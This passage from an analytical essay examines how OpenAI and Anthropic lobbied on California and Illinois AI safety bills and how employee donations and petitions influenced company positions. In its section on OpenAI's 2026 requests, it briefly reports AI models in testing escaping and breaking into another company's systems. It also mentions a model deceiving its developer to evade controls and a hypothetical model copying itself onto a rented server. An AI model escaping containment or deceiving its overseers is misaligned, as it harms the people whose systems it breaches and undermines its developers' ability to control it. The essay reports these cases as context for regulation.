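Anthropic stopped short of formally endorsing the bill. The subject line of its July letter included "SUPPORT IF AMENDED", while OpenAI's included "OPPOSE". The subject line of Anthropic's August letter gave only the bill's number and Wiener's name, but many readers took the letter as support. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* said that Anthropic backed the bill. Anthropic could therefore get credit for supporting the bill from people who cared about AI safety and still tell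 an investor that it hadn't supported it.

### Employees who took the other side

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, both former OpenAI employees, answered Kwon the next day. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they told Newsom and the legislature's leaders that they had joined the company to make its systems safe and resigned after losing trust in it. Saunders had been on the technical staff. Kokotajlo, who had refused OpenAI's exit agreement, had been on the policy staff and was now publicly attacking the company's lobbying.

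They argued that Kwon's federal alternatives did not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. OpenAI had already accepted most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments at the White House and at an international summit in Seoul, and they thought the main difference was that the bill would make those commitments binding. They called the warning about companies leaving California contrived, because the bill would apply to anyone doing business in the state, wherever they were based. They added that OpenAI had once said similar things about the European Union's AI law, and companies had not left.

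Saunders and Kokotajlo were less critical of Anthropic than of OpenAI. They disagreed with some of Anthropic's amendments but credited the company with raising specific concerns and changing its assessment when legislators addressed them. OpenAI rejected their account of its position in a statement to TechCrunch.

Current employees added their support on September 9, after both houses had passed the bill and while Newsom was deciding whether to sign it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a statement. The signatories wrote that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that companies could feasibly test for these dangers and guard against them.

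Tech.co reported 113 signatories. Of these, 37 worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The others included former employees and staff of companies that didn't oppose it, and some signed anonymously. The best-known signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google; Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI; and Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah.

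The 37 current employees who signed took a greater risk than the other signatories because they contradicted their employer while the governor was still deciding whether to sign the bill. They were a small share of the workforce at those companies, and the published counts don't show how many worked on policy. The statement is good evidence that OpenAI's and Google's positions did not reflect the views of all their technical experts, but it doesn't show whether anyone on their policy teams had unsuccessfully argued for the bill.

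### Whether Anthropic tried to weaken or kill the bill

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, later accused the company of lobbying hard to water down SB 1047 and of trying to kill it. He also claimed that it did better than other AI companies only because its own staff pressured it. He relied partly on the letters and partly on unnamed sources. A defender of Anthropic said the claim about watering down the bill was complicated and the other two were false. The defender argued that the company was trying to replace a strong bill that could not become law with a weaker one that could, although Newsom vetoed the weaker bill too.

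The letters and the bill's text settle much of the first charge, because they show that Anthropic did ask for a weaker bill, especially on fines before any harm occurs, customer checks and whistleblower protections. Samin objects that the law punishes reckless driving even when nobody crashes, and asks why it should treat reckless AI development more leniently. Anthropic's best answer is that traffic rules are old and well tested, whereas a regulator in 2024 might have written the wrong rules for AI. That is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but it does little to justify letting a company ignore its own plan without a fine, and Anthropic didn't ask for that.

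Samin gets some details wrong. Anthropic's July letter proposed that the state require safety plans, though Samin writes that the company opposed requiring them. Anthropic asked to narrow the whistleblower protections and exclude contractors, though he writes that it wanted to remove the protections. The final bill kept the customer checks, the catch-all harm and most of the whistleblower protection, so he is also wrong that Anthropic got all or part of every request except the longer deadline for reporting incidents. He calls Amodei's "halfway" misleading on that basis. Of the six main requests, the legislature fully adopted two, partly adopted two and largely refused two. "Halfway" is reasonable by that count, although the concession on fines mattered more than several of the refusals.

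Samin is right that Anthropic never formally supported SB 1047. This didn't break a promise, because Anthropic had committed to support the bill only if the legislature made every change it requested. It could still have written "support" once it thought the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

The evidence that Anthropic tried to kill the bill is much weaker. Samin argues that Anthropic proposed changes touching the responsibilities of every committee in the legislature, which would have given each committee another chance to stop the bill. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, made a similar accusation at the time, and Anthropic replied that it wanted to focus the bill on the safety of the most advanced models. The July letter contains no request to send the bill back to earlier committees, and the bill went from Appropriations to a floor vote. But Anthropic sent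 the letter after the Senate had voted, with about five weeks left in the session, when any large rewrite could have killed the bill. The letters don't show what Anthropic intended, though private conversations with legislators might.

It is unclear whether the original bill would have failed without amendments. The Senate had passed it 32 to 1, but the opposition from Congress came after that vote. According to *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024), Wiener called the amendments "very reasonable" and said they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others. He had a motive to call his own compromise sensible, but he also knew the votes better than anyone at Anthropic did. The Assembly then gave the bill 48 votes, seven more than it needed, and some of those votes may have depended on the amendments.

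The amendments achieved less with Newsom. He said he objected to the bill's focus on large, expensive models. Anthropic had accepted that focus, and none of its requests would have changed it. If that was his real reason, the amendments did nothing to persuade him. If he was mainly responding to the companies and members of Congress who opposed the bill, a clear endorsement from a leading developer might have helped a little, but Anthropic decided not to give one.

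The charge about internal pressure matters most for anyone deciding whether to work at such a company, and the public documents can't settle it. Samin's sources told him that Anthropic's leaders first argued to staff that a patchwork of state laws would be terrible, and reduced their opposition only after employees objected. Drafts of the July letter and internal discussion of it would show whether this is true. If it is, employees moved a major company from opposing a safety bill to telling the governor that it was probably worth having, which is what supporters of taking these jobs hope for. But Samin doesn't describe the policy team as the source of that pressure. He says its members told worried colleagues that there were politics they didn't know about.

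## How OpenAI and Anthropic changed their positions on state laws in 2025 and 2026

Senator Wiener's second bill, SB 53, asked much less of AI companies than SB 1047 had. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, while OpenAI lobbied against it. OpenAI then backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from lawsuits over mass deaths. By August 2026, SB 53 was law and OpenAI wanted California to make it stricter.

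### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies most fully to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic (2025) summarised the main duties when it endorsed the bill. A company must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and report publicly on its risk assessments before it deploys a powerful new model. It must give the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses only internally. The bill also protects whistleblowers. Companies generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

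SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement, yearly audit and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 also covers only developers, not computing providers or auditors. Its fines are much lower too, capped at $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047's limits rose with the cost of the model.

SB 53 is tougher than the final version of SB 1047 in one respect, because it lets the state fine a company for breaking its own published framework even if this causes no harm or imminent threat. But the company can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic weakened its scaling policy in February 2026, and it did not prevent this.

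The law looks a lot like the version of SB 1047 that Anthropic asked for in July 2024, in which developers would have decided what went into their own safety plans. But legislators left out the liability clause that Anthropic had offered in exchange.

### Opposite positions on the same bill

On August 11, 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom about state AI regulation without naming SB 53. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, and it already had a federal testing agreement. OpenAI could therefore have complied without doing anything new, and California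 would probably have had little say over whether it kept either promise.

Other opponents complained, mostly in private meetings at Wiener's office, that the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and contribute to a patchwork of state laws, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

Anthropic's endorsement of the bill on September 8 was the first from a large AI company, KQED reported. The legislature had until that Friday to pass the bill, business groups still opposed it, and Newsom had vetoed its predecessor. So Anthropic took a side while the outcome was uncertain, which it had avoided doing with SB 1047. It also suggested strengthening the law later by watching for powerful models that fall below the computing threshold, requiring more detail about tests and safeguards, and letting regulators update the rules.

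But Anthropic waited until Wiener had narrowed the bill. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* reports that about a week earlier, he had limited the detailed disclosures to companies above the $500 million threshold, so smaller developers of advanced models would have to publish only high-level information. OpenAI never publicly backed the bill, but Politico, in a report that KQED linked to, described "apparent input from OpenAI" and others in the amendments.

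Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. A year later Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". That is misleading about 2025, though it may fairly describe OpenAI's position since the bill became law.

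### Two bills in Illinois

In April 2026 OpenAI backed Illinois SB 3444. The bill would have shielded a developer that published a safety plan from liability for a disaster that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer caused it intentionally or recklessly. The bill had no provision for enforcing the plan. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on liability bills in other states, called the approach "pretty indefensible" in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026).

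Anthropic opposed SB 3444, which its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported SB 3261 instead, which required public safety and child protection plans, created an incident reporting system, and made developers liable if a model seriously harmed a child. SB 3444 would have given Anthropic legal protection too, but the company gave up fairly little by opposing it, since experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass.

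OpenAI then retreated. According to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Lehane said that OpenAI's blanket support for SB 3444 had been an oversight and that the company had never supported the liability shield. This is hard to believe as it stands, because the shield was the main thing the bill offered developers. OpenAI had also sent Caitlin Niedermeyer to testify for the bill, and a spokesperson had praised the bill's approach in writing.

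OpenAI had endorsed a third bill, SB 315, by the time legislators passed it in May. Anthropic says it was the first AI company to endorse the bill. The House approved it 110 to 0, the Daily Herald reported, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

SB 315 repeats most of SB 53 and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit a significant new obligation and the first of its kind in the United States. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement in its RAISE Act, but it was dropped during months of negotiation that industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human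 Rights' *Show Your Work*. Three technology trade groups opposed the Illinois audit as premature, so OpenAI and Anthropic were at odds with much of their own industry.

The audit tests whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. It also doesn't begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

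OpenAI quickly tried to make SB 315 both the model for other states' laws and the upper limit on them. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, dated July 15, Lehane (2026) urged other states to copy three elements: a published framework with risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. Lehane warned that adding much more would lead to "policy creep" and argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

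### What OpenAI asked for in August and September

In late July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped and broken into another company's systems, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed four kinds of critical safety incident in its analysis of the bill. Three involve death, injury or harm the law calls catastrophic, and the other involves a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

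On August 21 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. It described these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That description covers what had just happened to OpenAI, but it would leave out a model that escaped its test environment and copied itself onto a rented server without accessing anyone's confidential information. The legislature had only ten days left in its session, so any amendment would probably have to wait until 2027.

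In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on Congress on September 9 to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. OpenAI had already said in July that federal law should include independent audits, incident reporting and strong security standards. The September call was more urgent and added common rules on when AI development should slow or stop. Lehane wanted the requirements to cover only the few richest developers of the most capable systems. Six days later, Lehane backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as OpenAI's first support for a federal audit mandate.

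The September post also endorsed four California bills that the legislature had already passed, including two on audits. SB 813 sets criteria for designating organisations to verify the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. Newsom signed both on the day OpenAI announced its support, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) shows that the bills had been public since at least June, so OpenAI had months to endorse them before the legislature finished voting. Lehane wrote that the company had reconsidered some of the bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

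### Federal preemption

Both companies say they prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but they have differed over what should happen until Congress acts. Anthropic objected to displacing state laws before Congress had replaced them. In a New York Times essay, Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, though he accepted that a federal transparency standard could eventually replace them. Three months later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, writing that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

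OpenAI has tried several ways to limit state regulation of AI. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to give companies relief from state AI laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. That August, its letter to Newsom asked California to accept those voluntary arrangements as compliance. Testifying for Illinois SB 3444 in April 2026, Niedermeyer warned that a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" could create friction without improving safety much, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* notes that the bill would have lapsed if Congress passed an overlapping law.

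Reverse federalism, the state-by-state strategy, is more favourable to state laws, but it also ends in a federal law. In July Lehane wrote that he looked forward to "a single national frontier safety regime", which suggests that states could not go further once it existed. In September he wrote that states should keep raising their standards until Congress acts, and that harmonising their laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place". He did not say plainly in either post whether a state could keep a stricter law after the federal one passed. For a safety-motivated employee at OpenAI, what a draft federal bill says about stricter state laws may matter more than any of the company's endorsements.

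### What the endorsements cost

A company can endorse a law that wouldn't change its own conduct, so the table compares the main positions by how far each bill had progressed and what it would add to the company's existing duties.

| Position | Stage of the bill | New burden on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic backs SB 53, September 2025 | Last week of the session, outcome uncertain | Small: it already published a framework and test results, but the duty to publish became binding |
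| Anthropic and OpenAI back Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Before the governor signed | Moderate: a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| OpenAI asks to strengthen SB 53, August 2026 | No amendment close to passing | Moderate: a legal duty to continue monitoring it had begun to expand |
| OpenAI backs SB 813 and AB 1405, September 2026 | Passed, and signed the same day | Very small: both regulate auditors |
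| OpenAI backs SB 1119, September 2026 | Passed | Larger: age checks, risk assessments and audits for companion chatbots used by minors |
| OpenAI backs AB 1864, September 2026 | Passed | None: it covers companies that make synthetic DNA |

The August request is the hardest of these to judge. OpenAI said in a public post, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law would make its rivals pay for the same safeguards. Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, argued that this could build a regulatory "moat" around established companies. SB 53's $500 million threshold weakens that argument, because it exempts most start-ups from the law's heavier duties. The companies most affected would be OpenAI's large competitors, which can afford to comply. Kimura also said the protections might be needed anyway.

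### Why OpenAI changed its position

The July incidents can't explain why OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in Illinois, because the endorsement came about two months earlier. They explain its August request to California much better. On July 15 Lehane was still warning states about policy creep, but five weeks later OpenAI asked California for a new duty that closely fitted its own incident. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its technology and how fast that technology is advancing. The August request supports this. The SB 315 endorsement is consistent with it, but nothing as dramatic as the July incidents had happened by then.

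The companies' expectation of regulation better explains what they did in the spring. California and New York had already passed laws, and the Illinois bill won every vote cast in the House. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives now saw some regulation as inevitable and concentrated on making the rules as favourable as possible. A company with that view would endorse a bill that was likely to pass, ask other states to copy it, and discourage them from adding to it. OpenAI did all of this between May and July. Its late support for SB 813 and AB 1405 fits too. The August request fits less well, because no legislature was about to require monitoring during training. Still, OpenAI could expect lawmakers to respond to an embarrassing incident, and proposing a definition first might help it get a narrow one.

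Competition for researchers could also have pushed OpenAI toward supporting regulation. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must embrace regulation to keep their best scientists, and some employees claim credit for the company's shift. But companies were already competing fiercely for researchers in 2025, when OpenAI was lobbying against SB 53. Researchers had bargaining power because they were scarce, but something else must have led them to use it on state legislation in 2026.

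The influence of policy staff is the hardest to test, because outsiders can't see when an internal memo changed a decision. Lehane signed both the 2025 letter and the 2026 posts, so OpenAI's change of position didn't follow a change in who led the policy team. The SB 3444 episode also counts slightly against the staff. Either they recommended a bill without paying attention to its central provision, or management changed its mind and found "oversight" a more comfortable explanation. In either case, OpenAI's policy staff were presenting the weaker position in public that April, though some of them may have argued against it in private.

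These explanations can work together. Suppose an OpenAI analyst had written a memo in June recommending that the law cover models still in training, and management had rejected it as policy creep. After the incidents, when executives suddenly needed a response, the memo would have been the quickest one to adopt. The analyst would have mattered, since without the memo OpenAI might have asked for something vaguer or waited longer. But an outsider comparing the dates would credit only the incidents.

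### Whether Anthropic's support shows influence or self-interest

The July incidents can't explain Anthropic's endorsements, which came earlier. Self-interest can explain much of Anthropic's support, because a company that already spends money on safety and disclosure gains if its rivals must do the same. Amodei told KQED that SB 53 made companies disclose how they test for catastrophic risks, and added that this was "something that Anthropic actually already does". Anthropic also argued that, without the law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

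That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was in much the same position. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had adopted similar practices, so SB 53 would have cost OpenAI little more than it cost Anthropic, yet OpenAI opposed it. Something besides the cost of compliance must explain why the two companies differed in 2025, such as the views of Anthropic's founders, the value of its reputation for caution, or arguments from its staff. The founders' views may well be a sufficient explanation. Amodei had told Newsom in 2024 that Congress was unlikely to act in time, and he gave much the same reason for backing SB 53.

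Anthropic's support for SB 315 is somewhat better evidence that it will accept a burden, since the yearly audit is a new obligation. Its support for SB 3261 is harder to interpret, because liability for harm to children would probably worry OpenAI, which offers a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, more than Anthropic.

Endorsing SB 53 also earned Anthropic goodwill that it could use elsewhere. Wiener said that it can be hard to tell where AI companies will come down on safety, but "Never Anthropic." Yet a year earlier Anthropic had asked for a weaker SB 1047. A legislator who takes Wiener's praise at face value may look less closely at the next amendment Anthropic requests, so even sincere support for one bill can provide cover for a request to change another.

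A more demanding test would be a law that stopped Anthropic from doing something it wanted to do, such as releasing a profitable model that an outside body considered too dangerous. Neither SB 53 nor SB 315 does this. SB 1047 would have forbidden some releases, but Anthropic never endorsed it.

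## Pressure from researchers outside the policy teams

Employees outside the policy teams also try to influence an AI company's politics. In 2026 technical researchers at OpenAI objected to a super PAC that the company's president was funding, and he stopped giving it money. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed a petition asking the US government to help prepare for a possible slowdown in AI development. Some researchers say they helped persuade the company to stop resisting regulation. If they are right, researchers may have changed OpenAI's lobbying more than its policy staff did.

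### Why managers listen to researchers

AI companies compete for the few people who can improve the best models. In 2025 this competition drove pay for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, Curi reports. Some researchers also have favourable vesting schedules, so they probably lose less than other employees if they leave early. A rival would hire them at once, and their old employer's next model might be worse.

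Policy staff are easier to replace than researchers. Hall and Sun's headcount suggests a large pool of candidates, and political experience transfers between industries. Curi reports that one of OpenAI's three recent state policy hires, Jessica Schumer, came from Amazon. A state lobbyist who quit over a letter would cause some trouble, but OpenAI could probably fill the post before the next legislative session.

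Researchers can also complain in public, because their employers mostly let them post what they like about the AI race. Samuel Marks, for example, backed Jacob Coxon's warnings about Anthropic and wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reported. A lobbyist who posted that would have to explain it to the senators they meet.

Most of this power depends on how many people act together. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its deal with the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI can survive losing one executive, but it would struggle if several hundred researchers left together. When its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, staff threatened to leave in large numbers, and Microsoft promised a job to anyone who did. The board gave way, and Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain had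 ended the crisis. Those employees used their power to bring back a chief executive, so hard-to-replace staff can use it for any goal that enough of them share, whether or not it advances safety.

### Brockman and Leading the Future

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) described it as a $100 million campaign against tougher AI laws and the lawmakers behind them, led in part by OpenAI's president and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Leading the Future says it supports federal rules and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation.

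The super PAC announced that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. The couple paid the first $25 million. In February 2026 the super PAC said the rest would arrive by the end of March, but it hadn't arrived by the end of June, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, was in a group that advised on creating the super PAC. OpenAI says he has no current involvement. In May the director of Build American AI, a group affiliated with the super PAC, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four bodies funding his project and that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI.

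Many staff saw little difference between the president's money and the company's. Employees criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, and at a tense meeting in May they pressed Lehane to explain how the company and the super PAC were connected. On June 1, according to Lovely, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon previewed a public statement for employees.

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said that no outside political group spoke for the company. It described Brockman's donations as personal and said OpenAI neither directed Leading the Future nor had visibility into its operations. It also said that OpenAI had never donated to a super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that employees were free to donate as private citizens. It criticised astroturfing, or disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one.

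80,000 Hours appears to have had this case in mind when it wrote that OpenAI employees had obtained clarifications and commitments about political activity. Most of the statement was clarification. According to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, Lehane had already told staff in February that OpenAI wouldn't fund such groups because it wanted to control its own political spending. The main new commitment was to be open about any change of approach, which would still let OpenAI start donating. The statement also left out Lehane's part in setting up the super PAC. But Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said employees could now show the statement to congressional staff.

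Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and distracting people there. He wrote that he and Anna had "no plans to donate more at this time". He never announced this publicly, and the New York Times first reported it on September 30.

Lovely credits employees with forcing Brockman to back down, and his Slack message supports this, since he mentioned the effect on staff just before saying he wouldn't pay. But he may have had doubts of his own. In a May interview he said he didn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions, and in the Slack message he wrote that he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). The couple had also missed the March date before the May meeting with Lehane. Paperwork might have caused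 the delay, or Brockman might already have been hesitating, perhaps because colleagues had complained earlier.

Yildirim stresses the public backlash against AI and data centres, which made any link to the super PAC embarrassing. Some of that backlash came too late to explain the June message. Democratic campaign staffers did not publish their letter urging the party to reject the super PAC's money until September. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC to which OpenAI employees gave money, launched on June 18, a week after Brockman wrote to staff, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). The alliance later said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had caused the reversal. Staff objections most likely turned a late payment into a decision not to pay.

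The decision left Leading the Future with less money but still well funded. Its main super PAC had raised $75.8 million by June 30, and the missing $25 million would have increased that by a third. By then the network had spent about $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and narrowly lost a primary for Congress in June.

### What employees and companies gave

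Some OpenAI researchers not only objected but also gave money to the other side. The table combines figures from *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) and *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026), the latter compiled for the news site Mission Local. Dream NYC was a super PAC that supported Bores. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, was running for Congress.

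| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Seven OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | More than $215,000 |
| One OpenAI employee | Dream NYC | $200,000 |
| 16 OpenAI employees | Bores's campaign | $86,000 |
| 17 OpenAI employees | Wiener's campaign | $93,000 |
| Five Anthropic employees | Public First | $2.2 million |
| One Anthropic employee | Dream NYC | $790,000 |
| 45 Anthropic employees | Bores's campaign | $254,000 |
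| 34 Anthropic employees | Wiener's campaign | About $200,000 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Public First | $1 million |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |

The OpenAI employees in the table gave about $594,000, and one research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave at least $400,000 of that. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. Because most of the money came from him, the totals don't measure how many of his colleagues agree. The number of donors is a better guide, but a few dozen people are a small part of OpenAI's workforce. The four Guardrails Alliance donors Fearn names are all researchers or research engineers.

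Most of these figures come from federal election filings, in which donors state their employer. Pho and Waldron covered January 2025 to June 2026 and found only two OpenAI donors to the Guardrails Alliance, who gave $205,000. Fearn's count of seven is higher because it includes gifts the Alliance had disclosed to WIRED that hadn't yet appeared in filings. Pho and Waldron also report that the Brockmans gave $50 million to two political networks. This $50 million is separate from the pledge, because half of it went to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump.

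An earlier count, in Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, covered only gifts made directly to campaigns. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000 in 302 donations and OpenAI employees more than $300,000 in 162. About a third of the Anthropic money went to Bores and Wiener, and some of the rest may have had nothing to do with AI. Filings list individual donors only once their gifts total $200, and some filings contain mistakes. One listed a $17,500 donor as an OpenAI employee two years after that person had left for Anthropic.

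Anthropic's staff gave far more than OpenAI's, but their gifts are weaker evidence of pressure on an employer, because their company and chief executive were funding the same cause. Anthropic announced its $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sideline" while others wrote AI policy. Gold, reporting for CNN, calls Public First Action a super PAC, while Futurism, citing the New York Times, describes it as a nonprofit that can run political advertisements without naming its donors. Anthropic also set up a political action committee in April that had collected $119,019 from employees by late May.

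These gifts deserve the same suspicion that Brockman's attracted. A company, its chief executive and its staff are all helping to elect the people who may regulate it. Wiener has praised Anthropic's consistency on safety, and its employees have given his campaign about $200,000. They probably support him because of his AI bills, which would bind their employer, but voters have reason to discount his praise a little. The main difference in Anthropic's favour is that it gave in its own name, so the money clearly represents the company.

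OpenAI's researchers took a more personal risk by donating against their president. Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode, thought the donations suggested that OpenAI staff felt free to oppose their leaders. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that the donors had talent that is hard to replace and, presumably, job security. Policy employees have the same legal right to donate, and OpenAI promises to respect it. But executives might stop sharing their plans with a lobbyist who funded the super PAC opposing Brockman's.

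### The petition to pace AI development

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control them. They said industry and government might need to buy time, but that competition stopped any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

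News reports give different numbers of signatories mainly because people kept signing. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 on the first day. The petition's website then showed 1,171, and the total had passed 1,200 by July 29, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). It had reached 1,324 by August 2, according to the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2026). Nolan's figure of more than 1,300 in September and Curi's of more than 1,000 in October therefore describe the same list, with Curi's rounded down.

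The petition was much less of a rebellion than the donations. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The petition neither asked any company to slow down nor endorsed a bill. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many signatories wanted only the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

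Signing therefore required little of the companies, and it may have given them some cover. A senator who sees Amodei and Pachocki on the list could conclude that the companies are already restraining themselves. OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28, a month after the petition appeared. That didn't contradict the text, but it could easily have surprised a reader.

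The petition could still limit what the companies say later. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni put the number of OpenAI signatories at 394. OpenAI's lobbyists would find it awkward to tell Congress that pacing is unworkable after so many colleagues, including the chief scientist, asked for the means to do it. The petition may also have encouraged Lehane's September call for common rules on slowing down, although the July incidents were a strong reason for it anyway.

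### Whether researchers changed OpenAI's policy

Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation and the candidates who supported it. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but attributed the change to what the company was seeing in its technology.

The best evidence that researchers can influence company policy comes from Illinois. Employees complained about OpenAI's support for SB 3444, the liability shield bill, and within weeks the company had switched its support to SB 315. The complaints came early enough to have influenced the switch, though OpenAI also had a political reason to back a bill that was likely to pass.

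A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which was no longer leading on policy. This adds some weight to the claim that researchers have influence, because the source wants different things from them and still agrees that they have power. But both have reasons to exaggerate. Researchers who stay at a company they consider dangerous would like to think they are improving it, and an official whose negotiations have stalled may want someone to blame. A White House official disagreed with the complaint, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and pointing to an accord it had just signed with the president.

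"Neutered" is also a strange word for a policy team that has begun to endorse audits and incident reporting. The source's complaint makes more sense if it is about reliability. Officials who negotiate with OpenAI want to know that its position will last, and Curi found policymakers frustrated that AI companies opposed proposals at some points and supported them at others. If researchers can overturn a position, officials have less reason to rely on a lobbyist's promise, even when the researchers are right. Such reversals also reduce the cover that policy staff can give, since a senator who has watched OpenAI change sides may trust its next letter less.

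Researchers seem to have had the most influence when they could state their demand in one sentence and the company's conduct was already embarrassing. Brockman could stop donating without changing a product, and OpenAI could drop a bill that experts thought was unlikely to pass. There is much less evidence that researchers have influenced the wording of bills, or lobbying that helps them do their own work. They need data centres to train their models, and Yildirim reports that OpenAI is among the backers of a new group that hopes to prevent bans on building them. Researchers' freedom to dissent is also limited. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, saying they had mishandled information.

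### What policy staff can still do

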